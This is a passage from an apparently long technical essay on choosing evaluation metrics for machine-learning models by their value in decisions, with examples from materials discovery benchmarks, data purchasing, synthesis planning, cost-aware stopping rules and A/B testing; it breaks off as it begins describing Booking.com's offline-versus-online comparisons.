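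Correlation can mislead in a similar way when the test data cover a wide range. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* gives the example of ESOL, a set of solubility measurements that spans more than 13 orders of magnitude. A model can correlate well with the data over that range and still be unable to distinguish between drug candidates, whose solubilities differ much less.

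*Accelerating the discovery of high-performance nonlinear optical materials using active learning* (2025) describes the same problem in a search for crystals that double the frequency of laser light. Some models had reasonable average errors and ranked the materials roughly correctly overall, but were much less effective at finding the best 15%. Even with MODNet, one of the better models, researchers would have had to evaluate about 40% of the materials to find all of that 15%.

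### Replaying a search

A more direct test is to let a model search through materials whose properties are already known and count what it finds. Kim and colleagues simulated such searches in 2019. In *Quantifying the Performance of Machine Learning Models in Materials Discovery*, Borg, Muckley and colleagues (2022) developed measures for these tests, building on work by Rohr and colleagues on catalysts. They used the measures to examine whether lower prediction error leads to more discoveries.

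They took 2,154 measured band gaps and set aside 10% for measuring prediction error. They sorted the rest by size into ten equal groups and made one group the target. The model, a random forest, began with 50 materials from outside the target group. In each of the 99 rounds that followed, it selected one more material, received the true band gap, and retrained. The team ran 100 trials for each target and compared four rules for selecting the next material:

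- closest prediction: the material whose predicted band gap is nearest the middle of the target range
- most likely hit: the material most likely to fall in the target range, given the prediction and its uncertainty
- most uncertain: the material whose band gap the model is least sure of
- random choice

Discovery yield, one of three measures of how well a search went, is the share of all target materials found by a given round. The group with the largest band gaps contained 193 materials, and after 20 rounds the "most likely hit" rule had found about 7% of them (13 or 14).

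Discovery probability is the chance that a particular round finds a target material. For the same group and rule, the first round found one in 40 of 100 trials, and the last round in 60. The sum of the discovery probabilities over all rounds is the average number of finds.

The acceleration factor is the number of rounds that random search needs for a given number of finds, divided by the number that the model needs. If random search takes ten rounds and the model takes five, the factor is 2. (The formula printed in the paper has this fraction upside down, but the paper's worked example and results follow the definition given here.)

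With the "most likely hit" rule, the acceleration factor for five finds was 5.6 for the smallest band gaps and 5.0 for the largest, but 2.9 and 3.0 for the two middle groups. Random search needs about 50 tests to find five materials in any group, so the model needed about 9 or 10 tests at the extremes and 17 in the middle. This is encouraging for laboratories, which usually want extreme materials. But the first find at the extremes came only about twice as fast as with random search, so a project that needs a single success can expect a smaller gain.

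Lower prediction error did not reliably mean finding more target materials. In the search for materials with the smallest band gaps, the "most uncertain" rule reduced prediction error fastest but found targets more slowly than random choice. In the search for the largest band gaps, the "most likely hit" rule was best at both reducing error and finding targets. When Borg and colleagues searched for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, some models found targets even though their errors were about as large as if they had predicted the average for every material.

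The "most uncertain" rule is meant to improve the model, not to find targets, which makes the band-gap result less surprising. The experiments also used only one type of model and mainly varied the rule for choosing the next material. They show that a search can succeed even when the model's average error is poor, but they don't show how often the model with the lower error is the worse of two for discovery. To find out, researchers would have to test many different models on the same candidates.

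### Matbench Discovery

Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2024) did this with 13 models in *Matbench Discovery*, where the task was to predict which crystals are stable. A crystal is stable if no combination of other known crystals with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The lowest energies such combinations can reach form a boundary called the convex hull, and a crystal's energy above this boundary is its hull distance. The values in the four-material example are hull distances.

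The models could train on about 154,000 crystals from the Materials Project, a public database. The test set contained 215,488 other crystals, which researchers had designed by swapping elements in known ones. The reference answers on stability came from density-functional theory (DFT), a slow calculation based on quantum mechanics, which classed 32,942 of the test crystals (15%) as stable. Each model had to work from a crystal's initial design, before its atoms had settled into their final positions, because calculating those positions is the slow step that the model is meant to avoid.

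Several scores describe the results. Precision is the share of the crystals flagged as stable that really are stable, so it equals the hit rate if the team tests everything the model flags. Recall is the share of all stable crystals that the model flags. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains that F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. The benchmark's acceleration factor is precision divided by the share of stable crystals in the test set, so it compares finds per test, whereas Borg and colleagues compared tests per find. Because 15% of the crystals are stable, the factor cannot exceed about 6.5.

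| Model | Mean absolute error | Precision | Recall | F1 | Acceleration factor | Hit rate in the model's top 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGCNN | 0.138 | 44% | 61% | 0.507 | 2.86 | 59% |
| CGCNN+P | 0.113 | 39% | 69% | 0.500 | 2.56 | 58% |
| CHGNet | 0.063 | 51% | 76% | 0.613 | 3.36 | 85% |
| MACE | 0.057 | 58% | 80% | 0.669 | 3.78 | 80% |
| EquiformerV2 + DeNS | 0.036 | 77% | 86% | 0.815 | 5.04 | 97% |

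CGCNN is a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds. CGCNN+P is the same network, also trained on examples in which the atoms are slightly out of place, to prepare it for crystals whose atoms have not yet settled into position. The extra examples cut its average error by 18% but lowered its F1 score and acceleration factor. Riebesell and colleagues explain that CGCNN+P's predictions cluster more tightly around zero, so even a small error often changes the classification.

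The scores don't quite prove that CGCNN+P is worse, because it also flagged about 12,500 more crystals than CGCNN, and its list contained about 2,900 more stable ones. A team would prefer the longer list if finding a stable crystal were worth more than about four tests, and in the invented laboratory it is worth 20. A fairer comparison gives both models the same number of tests. Among the 10,000 crystals that each model ranked as most stable, 59.3% of CGCNN's picks were stable and 58.3% of CGCNN+P's. So CGCNN+P's lower average error didn't give it a better list at that length either.

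A program that predicts the average value for every crystal would have an error of 0.124, lower than CGCNN's. But it could not tell any two crystals apart, whereas the crystals CGCNN flagged were stable almost three times as often as crystals picked at random.

### False positives near the line

Most misclassifications occur close to a hull distance of zero. Riebesell and colleagues use the name "triangle of peril" for the region where a model's average error is larger than the crystal's distance from zero. In this region, an average-sized error in the wrong direction is enough for the model to classify an unstable crystal as stable, or a stable one as unstable.

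The two kinds of mistake don't cancel out, because more crystals lie just above the line than just below it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *CrystalJev* that the benchmark has 1.6 times as many crystals within 0.025 above the line as within 0.025 below it. If there are 160 unstable crystals just above the line and 100 stable ones just below, and errors move a quarter of each group across, then 40 unstable crystals join the list of predicted successes and 25 stable ones leave it.

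As a result, a prediction of exactly zero does not mean a 50% chance of being stable. Kang and colleagues looked at crystals with predictions within 0.005 of zero. For models called interatomic potentials that were trained only on Materials Project data, 19% to 46% of these crystals were stable, depending on the model.

A cut-off at zero therefore implicitly assumes something about costs, as the 50% threshold for pneumonia does. Kang and colleagues calculate that it is the best cut-off for these models only if a failed attempt costs between 18% and 48% of the value of a find. In the invented laboratory, a test costs 5% of the value of a find, so a laboratory with those prices and enough tests should also try many crystals with predictions somewhat above zero. If the attempt is a synthesis that costs 70% of the value of a find, the cut-off should be below zero. At that price, replacing the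 fixed cut-off with calibrated probabilities was worth about 13 extra finds per 1,000 candidates for the median model.

### Whether error and discovery now agree

Models have improved much since the first 13. In late November 2026, the best F1 score on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard was 0.935, from DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, which had an average error of 0.017. To see whether lower error now goes with better discovery more reliably, we can compare every pair of models with different average errors and count how often the one with the lower error does worse at discovery.

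| | First 13 models (2024) | 49 models listed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different average errors | 78 | 1,130 |
| Lower-error model has the lower F1 | 7 (9%) | 24 (2%) |
| Lower-error model has the lower acceleration factor | 9 (12%) | 53 (5%) |

The rankings clearly agree more closely than they did, but mainly because the kinds of model on the leaderboard have changed. In 2024, every disagreement involved at least one model that had learned only from energies. The other six models were universal interatomic potentials, which also learn the forces on the atoms and use them to simulate how a crystal settles. Those six were in the same order by error, F1 and acceleration factor. Models of this kind now fill the leaderboard.

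Larger training sets have also reduced errors and raised discovery scores together. Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2026) released more than 110 million DFT calculations in *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, and models trained on them reached F1 scores above 0.9 with average errors near 0.02. When more data reduces a model's errors everywhere, including near zero, the average error is a reasonable guide to its discovery score.

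Average error is a poorer guide to small differences between models. For example, Nequip-OAM-XL has an average error of 0.020 and an acceleration factor of 5.87, while ORB v2 is higher on both, at 0.028 and 6.04. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* gives the likely reason. ORB v2 flags fewer crystals as stable, so it produces fewer false positives but misses 16% of the stable crystals, compared with 8.5% for Nequip-OAM-XL. A company that plans only a few tests might prefer ORB v2, while one that wants to find nearly every stable crystal would prefer Nequip-OAM-XL.

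F1 has the same weakness as average error when a team will test only a few candidates, because it depends on every crystal the model flags as stable. MACE has a lower average error and a higher F1 than CHGNet, but Kang and colleagues found that 99% of the 1,000 crystals CHGNet was most confident about were stable, compared with 86% for MACE. A team with 1,000 tests would have found about 130 more stable crystals with CHGNet.

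Kang and colleagues also used a statistical procedure that finds the longest shortlist whose expected share of failures stays within a limit. With a 10% limit, models whose F1 scores differed by less than 0.01 could produce shortlists that differed about ninefold in length. With a 20% limit, the same models' shortlists differed in length by at most a tenth. So a small change in the share of failures a project can tolerate may determine whether the choice of model matters.

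The leaderboard also has little room left to separate the best models. Its highest acceleration factor is 6.16, close to the maximum of 6.5, and *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* already described the benchmark as nearly saturated in 2025. The test crystals are no longer new either. Kang and colleagues found that 99.4% of them have a structural counterpart in Alexandria, a database that supplied training data for the newest models. Barroso-Luque and colleagues removed crystals that matched the benchmark from their own training set, which reduces the problem for models trained on it, but many of these models also train on a selection from Alexandria.

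### Two models for the invented laboratory

Suppose the laboratory compares two models. The high-error model's average error over all 10,000 candidates is about twice that of the low-error model. The laboratory tests each model's 200 highest-ranked candidates.

| | Low-error model | High-error model |
|---|---|---|
| Good materials found | 8 | 30 |
| Hit rate | 4% | 15% |
| Discovery yield (share of the 100 good materials) | 8% | 30% |
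| Acceleration factor over random testing | 4 | 15 |
| Value of the finds | $160,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost of the tests | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Profit before fixed costs | −$40,000 | $400,000 |

This can happen easily when good materials are rare. Suppose the models predict a quality score, and the low-error model misses by 1 point on each of the 9,900 ordinary candidates and by 10 points on each of the 100 good ones. Its average error is 1.09. The high-error model misses by 2 points on ordinary candidates and 3 on good ones, so its average error is 2.01. Because good materials are only 1% of the candidates, the low-error model can underrate them badly and still have the lower average error.

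The low-error model loses money even though its acceleration factor is 4. Random testing has a hit rate of 1% and the laboratory needs 5% to break even, so any factor below 5 means a loss. A factor of 6 would be close to perfect on Matbench Discovery, but here it would earn only $40,000. The factor measures how much better a model is than random choice, which may be a very poor standard.

Even the low-error model might be useful for a shorter search. Suppose four of its eight finds are among its top 20 picks. Those 20 tests cost $20,000 and find materials worth $80,000, for a profit of $60,000. The other 180 tests find four more materials and lose $100,000. The laboratory should therefore check how profit changes along the whole list before deciding how many candidates to test. If it compared the models only at 200 tests, it would wrongly conclude that the low-error model was useless.

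### Choosing a metric

The right metric depends on what the laboratory will do with the predictions. Engineers can take the following steps using past results, before anyone orders a new test.

1. Write down what limits the search. It may be a fixed number of tests, a required number of finds, or only the point at which further tests stop paying for themselves.
2. Choose the metric that matches. With a fixed number of tests, count the good materials among that many top picks. With a required number of finds, count the tests needed to reach it. If neither is fixed, add up the profit from testing every candidate above the cost threshold.
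3. Replay the search on materials with known results. If the model will retrain as results come in, retrain it in the replay too.
4. Run the same replay with random picks, with a simple rule such as a chemist's rule of thumb, and with any model already in use.
5. Repeat the replay with different starting data and with somewhat shorter and longer lists. A laboratory that plans 200 tests might also look at 100 and 400.
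6. Keep average error as a way of finding faults. If a model misses by far more on sulphides than on oxides, the engineers know where to look for the cause.

The metric in step 2 is for comparing finished models, not training them, because the number of good materials in the top 200 changes in jumps, as decision loss does.

When models find only a few good materials, chance can make equally good models look different. Two models that each find ten on average could find 7 and 13 in a single replay. A gap between 8 and 12 could therefore be luck, but the gap between 8 and 30 is too large to be. If the engineers try 20 models and keep the one with the most finds, its score will probably be too high, and they should check it on results they didn't use to choose it.

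Past results can also differ from the new candidates. Chemists usually test materials they already think are promising, so perhaps 10% of the laboratory's past tests succeeded, while only 1% of the new candidates are good. A model that quadruples the hit rate would score 40% in the replay but only 4% on the new candidates, where it would lose money. The replay should contain the same proportion of ordinary materials as the real search, or the engineers should correct the hit rate for the difference.

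A test is too easy if it includes materials very similar to those in the training data. Riebesell and colleagues removed 11,175 crystals from their test set that matched ones in the training data. A laboratory that plans to explore new chemistry can also hold out whole families of materials, for example by training on everything except sulphides and then using the model to search for good sulphides.

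Near-copies among the finds are a separate problem. Only about 20,000 of the roughly 33,000 stable crystals in the Matbench Discovery test set remain stable when compared with each other as well as with older crystals. If the laboratory's 30 good materials were all variants of a single compound, they would probably be worth much less than $600,000. A better measure may be the number of families in which the model finds at least one good material.

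Finally, the value of a discovery metric depends on its definition of success. Kang and colleagues generated 8,000 new candidates. In DFT calculations on the 100 that one model ranked highest, 98 were stable by the benchmark's definition, which compares each crystal only with those in the Materials Project. When the team added competing crystals from Alexandria, only 52 of the same 100 still counted as stable.

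## Paying for data and laboratory tests

The high-error model earns the hypothetical laboratory $400,000 before fixed costs, which include the cost of the labels used to train it. The training loss does not include this cost, so the engineers have to decide separately from training how much data to buy, which measurements to make and when to stop.

### When a measurement is worth its price

A measurement is worth buying if the expected improvement in later decisions is greater than its price. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information.

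Suppose a supplier offers the laboratory more labels for $50,000, and the model's hit rate is now 15% over 200 tests. If the labels raise it to 17%, the laboratory finds four more good materials, worth $80,000, and gains $30,000 after paying for the labels. If they raise it only to 16%, it finds two more, worth $40,000, and loses $10,000. The laboratory breaks even if the hit rate rises by 1.25 percentage points.

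The laboratory has to decide whether to buy the labels before it knows the new hit rate, so it has to average over the possible rates. If 16% and 17% are equally likely, the labels are worth $60,000 on average and the laboratory should buy them. If the labels are equally likely to leave the hit rate unchanged or raise it to 17%, they are worth $40,000 on average and the laboratory should not buy them.

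This calculation doesn't include prediction error. Labels that halve the error but leave the same 200 candidates at the top of the list are worth nothing to this search. Labels are worth more when they guide more decisions. With 1,000 tests instead of 200, raising the share of tested materials that are good by one percentage point would yield ten more good materials, worth $200,000.

If the $50,000 for new labels comes out of the $200,000 testing budget, the laboratory can run only 150 tests. It would then need a hit rate of 20% to find as many good materials as the 30 it would have found without the labels.

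A laboratory test can both find a good candidate and provide data for later choices. Suppose a test costs $1,000 and, for a candidate with a 3% chance of being good, returns $600 on average. The laboratory loses $400 on average, but it should still run the test if the result would add more than that to the value of its later choices.

### How much data to buy

Extra labels usually help less and less. Suppose a first $50,000 batch raises the hit rate from 15% to 17%, which brings in $80,000, and a second $50,000 batch raises it to 18%, which brings in another $40,000. The laboratory would be $10,000 better off buying only the first batch, even though the two together bring in $120,000 and cost $100,000.

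To forecast the benefit of more data, engineers use a learning curve, which relates a model's score to the number of training examples. They train the model on subsets of the data they already have, fit a curve to the scores and extend it. A common choice is a power law:

score = θ₁ × q^θ₂ + θ₃

Here q is the number of examples, and the three θs are numbers fitted to the scores.

Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, warn that a small error in a fitted learning curve can lead to a very large error in how much data is ordered. The longer journal version, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2025), gives an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Reaching 67% accuracy took 900,000 images. Two fitted curves were within 6% of the true accuracy at that size, but one gave an estimate of 580,000 images and the other 3 million.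 Learning curves are nearly flat at this stage, so a curve that is slightly too low reaches the target only with many more images.

Their method, Learn-Optimize-Collect, takes this uncertainty into account:

1. Train the model on subsets of the existing data and record the scores.
2. Resample those scores 500 times and fit a learning curve to each resample. Each curve gives its own estimate of how many examples the target requires. Together, the estimates give F(q), the probability that q examples will be enough.
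3. Choose the order that minimises the expected cost of the data plus the expected penalty for missing the target.
4. Buy the data, retrain, and repeat until the model reaches the target or the rounds run out.

With one round, the quantity to minimise in step 3 is

c × (q − q₀) + P × (1 − F(q))

where c is the price of an example, q₀ is the number the team already has, and P is the penalty. One more example costs c and reduces the expected penalty by P times the increase in F, so the team should stop where the two are equal.

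In the 2022 paper's example, a startup will lose an expected profit of $1,000,000 if its object detector for self-driving cars misses a target score, and each image costs $1. Suppose the startup has no images yet and its estimates of the number required follow a bell curve with a mean of 100,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000. If it buys 100,000 images, it has a 50% chance of failing, so its expected cost is $600,000. Buying about 149,000 minimizes the expected cost, lowering it to about $156,000, with a 0.7% chance of failing. If missing the target cost only $80,000, the cheapest plan would be to buy nothing and accept the loss.

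The penalty can be a rough guess. Raising it tenfold, to $10 million, increases the best order only from 149,000 to about 165,000. Mahmood and colleagues also found in experiments that changing the penalty by factors of ten usually had little effect on the quality of the plans.

Researchers compared the method with simple extrapolation on six image datasets. For each dataset, they tried a range of target scores and counted how often each method failed to buy enough data. Overspending is the cost beyond that of buying exactly enough data.

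| Dataset | Targets missed in one round: extrapolation | Targets missed in one round: Learn-Optimize-Collect | Targets missed in five rounds: extrapolation | Targets missed in five rounds: Learn-Optimize-Collect | Overspending by Learn-Optimize-Collect in five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 60% | 86% | 29% | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56% | 4% | 48% | 2% | 19% |
| ImageNet | 99% | 37% | 56% | 2% | 10% |
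| BDD100K (driving) | 77% | 12% | 23% | 0% | 35% |
| nuScenes (driving) | 95% | 52% | 62% | 0% | 4% |
| VOC (everyday objects) | 36% | 25% | 6% | 0% | 84% |

Buying data in several rounds helped both methods, because the team could measure the real score before ordering more. It also reduced the overspending that came from caution. On BDD100K, Learn-Optimize-Collect overspent by 203% with one round but by 35% with five.

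Most of the improvement seems to come from buying a safety margin. The researchers tried a version that estimated the same distribution but bought only its average, and it beat extrapolation on two of the six datasets. On ImageNet with five rounds, this version missed 82% of the targets, compared with 56% for extrapolation. An engineer could get part of the benefit by adding a fixed margin to the extrapolated order, as an earlier method by Mahmood and others did. Learn-Optimize-Collect has the advantage of basing the margin on the uncertainty and the penalty.

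The results may overstate how well the method works. The researchers took the scores from learning curves they had prepared in advance, because retraining for every order would have taken too much computing. The overspending figures leave out runs that missed the target. For most datasets, the penalty was 10 million times the price of an example, which makes buying a large margin of extra examples almost always worthwhile.

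The method is less reliable when a team can mix cheap and expensive data. Its plans sometimes called for far too much data. In one setting, the plans that met their target cost about 43 times the minimum on average, even after the researchers removed the most extreme 1% of results.

A target with a penalty fits a product that has to meet a clinical or safety standard. The invented laboratory has no target, because each extra percentage point in its hit rate is worth $40,000. It can still use the distribution of learning curves, but it should buy batches until the next one is expected to return less than its price.

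### Which examples to label

Engineers often label the examples whose predictions are most uncertain. This can waste money because the uncertainty may not affect any decision.

Suppose the van can take a route that costs 1.0 or a second route whose cost depends on the weather. For the second route, the model predicts a cost of 3.0 in heavy rain, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 4.0, and 1.05 in light rain, with a range of 0.90 to 1.20. The heavy-rain prediction is far less certain, but the first route costs less across its whole range. In light rain, either route could cost less, so the company should collect data on days with light rain.

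In Liu's test, the engineer compares the possible error in the prediction for each kind of case with the distance to the nearest point where the decision would change. In heavy rain, the possible error is 1.0 and the distance is 2.0, so more labels cannot change the route. In light rain, the possible error is 0.15 and the distance is 0.05, so more labels might change it. The test saves the most labels when few cases lie near a decision boundary.

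A label for a candidate near the decision boundary may have little value, because mistakes there also do little harm. Suppose the laboratory has spare tests and three groups of 100 candidates, and it can pay to learn the true share of good materials in a group.

| Group | Estimated share that is good | Possible true shares, equally likely | Decision without more data | Value of knowing the true share |
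|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 15% or 35% | Test | $0 |
| B | 5% | 4% or 6% | Makes no difference | $10,000 |
| C | 4% | 1% or 7% | Skip | $20,000 |

Group A is the most uncertain, but the laboratory should test it either way. Group B is exactly at the 5% threshold, but the laboratory can gain at most $20,000 from it. Group C is further from the threshold and has a 50% chance of being worth $40,000. If the information costs $15,000 per group, the laboratory should buy it only for group C.

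When the laboratory can run only 200 tests, labels usually matter only if they could move a candidate into or out of the top 200 on the list. Moving a candidate from 230th to 180th changes what the laboratory tests, but moving one from 5,000th to 3,000th doesn't.

Route planning allows another shortcut, because doubling every predicted travel time leaves the best route unchanged. Suppose one model predicts 10 and 20 minutes for two alternative roads, and another predicts 20 and 40. The first road is faster under both models, even though their predictions are far apart. If one model instead predicted 10 and 11 minutes and the other 11 and 10, the small difference would change which road is faster. Liu describes a method by Wan and colleagues that therefore looks for cases where the models' predictions differ in their relative sizes, which is much faster than running the solver for every pair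 of models.

Examples chosen in these ways are not a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. Engineers may need to reweight the examples in training, and should keep a separate random sample for estimating the model's error.

Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization*, let the engineer state the goal directly. The goal could be the error on a particular set of cases or the quality of the design that the model recommends. Retraining the model with every possible new label would take too long, so the method estimates the effect of each label from three things:

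- how much the goal would change if each of the model's parameters moved slightly
- how firmly the existing data fix each parameter
- how strongly the new label would pull on each parameter

The method gives a label a high score if the label would shift poorly determined parameters in a direction that improves performance on the goal. In experiments on image and text classification, standard mathematical search problems and neural network tuning, it needed fewer labels or evaluations than the usual uncertainty-based approaches. The score doesn't account for price, so a laboratory whose tests differ in price would have to adjust it, for example by dividing each score by the price of the test.

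*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes an automated laboratory that uses low-cost measurements to avoid unnecessary expensive ones. Suppose the invented laboratory has a $100 screen that passes every good material and rejects half of the bad ones. Testing a candidate with a 6% chance of being good earns $200 on average, and screening it first raises that to $570. The screen also lowers the break-even chance from 5% to about 3%. If a candidate has more than an 80% chance of being good, the laboratory should skip the screen, because the average savings from rejecting bad materials would be less than $100.

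### Making molecules in batches

The tests discussed so far each had their own price. In chemistry, however, the laboratory often has to make a molecule before testing it, and the cost of making it depends on what else is in the batch.

Suppose molecules A and B are made from the same intermediate, which costs $800 to make, and each then needs a final step costing $200. Molecule C costs $700 and shares nothing with them. C is the cheapest to make alone, since A and B would each cost $1,000. But A and B together cost $1,200, because the intermediate is made only once, while A and C together cost $1,700.

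SPARROW, a program presented by Fromer and Coley (2023), in *An algorithmic framework for synthetic cost-aware decision making in molecular design*, chooses the molecules and the ways to make them at the same time. The user gives each candidate a reward, which stands for the usefulness of testing it. Other software proposes chemical routes and estimates the chance that each reaction will work. SPARROW puts all the routes into one network and uses a solver to minimise

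−λ₁ × total reward + λ₂ × price of starting materials + λ₃ × reaction penalties

The penalty for a reaction is one divided by its chance of success, capped at 20. SPARROW counts each starting material and each reaction once, however many molecules depend on it. The user chooses the three weights, which determine how much extra cost is acceptable for a given reward.

The first case study used 14 molecules that might block a protein called ASCT2. The second used 121 molecules from an automated search for particular optical and chemical properties. The table compares SPARROW with choosing the molecules that have the highest rewards. Each price is the sum of the starting materials' prices per gram.

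| Case study | Method | Total reward | Price of starting materials | Reaction steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 molecules | Highest rewards | 6.2 | 322.6 | 44 |
| 14 molecules | SPARROW | 6.2 | 23.5 | 45 |
| 121 molecules | Highest rewards | 39.7 | 1,046.1 | 130 |
| 121 molecules | SPARROW | 39.5 | 97.4 | 68 |

SPARROW's plan in the second study also saved work because some candidates could be bought ready-made and some were intermediates in the routes to others. In the third study, SPARROW handled 300 variants of the cancer drug alectinib in about 13 hours, nearly all of it spent finding routes, prices and reaction conditions.

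The lower prices come partly from sharing and partly from choosing cheaper routes, since the comparison method used the most plausible route to each molecule regardless of price. The prices also don't account for how much of each material a chemist needs, and they exclude solvents and labour. Nobody made the molecules to check the plans. In these studies the reward represented predicted quality or similarity to a known drug, although it can also represent what chemists would learn from a test.

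Leaving out a cost altogether can be expensive. In the first study, with the weight on the cost of starting materials set to zero, SPARROW chose materials priced at 14,660.7 for a reward of 5.6. A weight of 0.01 reduced the price to 303.4 and the reward only to 5.2.

The original formula also treats a risky reaction the same whether one molecule or ten depend on it. In *Optimal compound downselection to promote diversity and parallel chemistry*, Fromer, Volkova and Coley (2025) instead multiply each molecule's reward by the chance that every step in its route works. A molecule with a reward of 0.9 and three steps that each work 80% of the time has an expected reward of 0.46. One with a reward of 0.6 and a single step that works 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.54, so it is the better choice if the costs are equal.

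The new version can also favour variety, so that a single chemical weakness is less likely to spoil the whole batch. One test used 9,621 candidate antibiotics and allowed up to eight reactions of a type that chemists could run in parallel. The eight molecules chosen came from four structural families without the preference for variety, and from eight with it.

### When to stop

Many laboratory campaigns stop according to a rule of thumb. *PerovAgent* (2026), an AI system that designs molecules for coating nanocrystals, has instructions to stop when its budget is nearly spent or when several rounds of searching near its best candidates have brought no improvement. *ALF* (Surana, Hawkins-Hooker and colleagues, 2026) provides general software that runs such campaigns for a fixed number of rounds. In each round the software fits a model, scores the candidates, has the best ones tested and adds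 the results to the data. A team can rehearse a campaign on recorded results and then switch to real tests by changing two lines of code.

A run of failures is weak evidence that a search is finished. With a hit rate of 15%, five tests in a row will fail 44% of the time, so a laboratory that stopped after five failures would often abandon a profitable search. Such a rule makes more sense for detecting equipment faults. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an operator tells an AI system that it may stop a chemistry campaign if the yield is zero five or six times in a row when some yield was expected, because the equipment may not be working.

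A spending limit caps how much a laboratory can lose, but it doesn't show whether the next test is worth its price. It does at least require the laboratory to keep good records of its spending. *CADAQUES* (2026), another framework for automated campaigns, charges every expense to a budget and records both the expected and the actual cost of each test. These records are useful because a higher cost raises the break-even hit rate. If the laboratory's $1,000 tests turn out to cost $1,300, that rate rises from 5% to 6.5%.

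Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, compare the value of the next test with its price. Bayesian optimisation is a search method that uses a model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose each test, usually to find a single best option. The expected improvement of a test is the average amount by which its result would beat the best so far, counting a worse result as zero. The rule is to stop when

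expected improvement ≤ cost of the test

for every remaining option.

Suppose a company will sell only its best material, and the best so far is worth $50,000. Candidate A has a 10% chance of being worth $65,000, so its expected improvement is $1,500, and its test costs $1,000. Candidate B has a 2% chance of being worth $90,000, so its expected improvement is $800, and its test costs $600. Both are worth testing. If the company tests A first and it succeeds, B's expected improvement falls to $500, which is less than its test costs, so the company should stop. The invented laboratory, by contrast, can sell every good material, so finding one does not make the next less valuable. It can keep testing until the best remaining candidate has less than a 5% chance of being good, unless it would learn enough from a further test to justify the loss.

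The rule comes from a puzzle called Pandora's box, in which someone pays to open boxes and keeps only the best prize. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1979 that a rule of this kind is optimal if opening one box gives no information about the others. But a test on one sulphide also gives information about similar sulphides. For such cases, Xie and colleagues prove only that, with either of two suitable ways of choosing tests, the money spent on tests plus the shortfall from the best possible result will on average be no greater than if the search stopped after the first test.

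The tests of this stopping rule used computing tasks, not laboratory work. On 35 neural-network tuning tasks, it ranked among the best three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 28 tasks and was the best on 7 to 14, depending on the cost of computing and how tests were chosen. In a second benchmark, two simple rules that stop when results have not improved recently did better on two of three datasets. The rule is therefore a good default for a project that can put a price on its results, but the evidence does not show that it always beats a rule of thumb.

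The rule can also stop a search too soon, because the model's estimates may change sharply while it has few results. Xie and colleagues therefore let no rule stop the search during the first 20 evaluations. With that precaution, the invented laboratory would spend $20,000 before the rule could take effect.

The review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends cost-aware methods when experiments differ in price. A laboratory still has to express results and costs in the same unit. Xie and colleagues give the example of someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds of computing to gain one percentage point of accuracy. A laboratory would similarly have to decide, for example, how much stronger an alloy must be to justify a week of testing.

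### How a badly calibrated model wastes a budget

All these calculations use the model's probabilities, so a badly calibrated model can lead a laboratory to buy the wrong tests. Suppose the model gives each of 100 candidates an 8% chance of being good, but only three are. The laboratory expects to earn $60,000 by testing them and loses $40,000 instead. If the laboratory tests only the highest-scoring candidates, overestimates do more damage than underestimates of the same size, because overrated candidates are more likely to be tested.

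Underestimates are harder to notice than overestimates. If the model gives each of 100 sulphides a 3% chance of being good, but 8 are good, the laboratory skips them all and misses a profit of $60,000. Retraining may never correct the mistake, because the laboratory collects no new results on sulphides.

Wrong estimates of uncertainty also waste money. If the model's ranges are too narrow, the company planning van routes may stop collecting data while its choice of route is still wrong. If the ranges are too wide, it will pay for labels on roads where the decision is already clear. Yao and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates for neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so their method avoids using them directly.

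A laboratory can check calibration as it goes by comparing the sum of the predicted probabilities in each batch with the number of good materials it finds. If the sum is 12 for a batch of 50 tests and the laboratory finds 5, bad luck is an unlikely explanation and the model needs recalibrating. The laboratory can also look for underestimates by testing a few candidates that the model ranks low. Twenty tests on a family of materials with a true hit rate of 10% have an 88% chance of finding at least one good material. If the true hit rate is 2%, those tests lose $12,000 on average.

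## Checking in use whether a better score brings a better result

A laboratory can replay a search on old results because a crystal has the same properties whichever model picks it. A model that serves people is harder to check this way, because what people do depends on what the model shows them. A hotel website has records of what visitors booked from its old model's lists, but not of what they would have booked from a different list.

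Companies therefore evaluate such models in two ways. In offline evaluation, engineers score a model on stored data, usually by checking how well it predicts what past users did. In online evaluation, they let the model serve real users and measure what happens. The usual method is a randomised controlled trial, which technology companies call an A/B test. The company randomly assigns each visitor to the current or the new model and compares the two groups' bookings. Because the assignment is random and both groups see the same prices in the same season, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the model.

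Suppose each model serves 100,000 visitors, and 5,000 book with the current model and 5,300 with the new one. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large only about once in 400 trials.

Offline evaluation is fast and exposes no users to a bad model, so engineers use it to choose the few models to trial. Choosing this way works only if a better offline score tends to bring a better result. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2013) at Microsoft warned in *Predictive Model Performance* that offline gains sometimes shrink or reverse in online tests.

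### Booking.com's comparisons

In 2019, Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez of Booking.com published an early systematic account of the problem, drawing on about 150 applications of machine learning at the company. Each comparison was between a model that had already proved its value in a trial and a proposed replacement. The researchers recorded the change in the offline score and, in a new trial, the change in a business measure such as the share of visitors who book. Motohashi (2019) reproduces their description of this method in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*.

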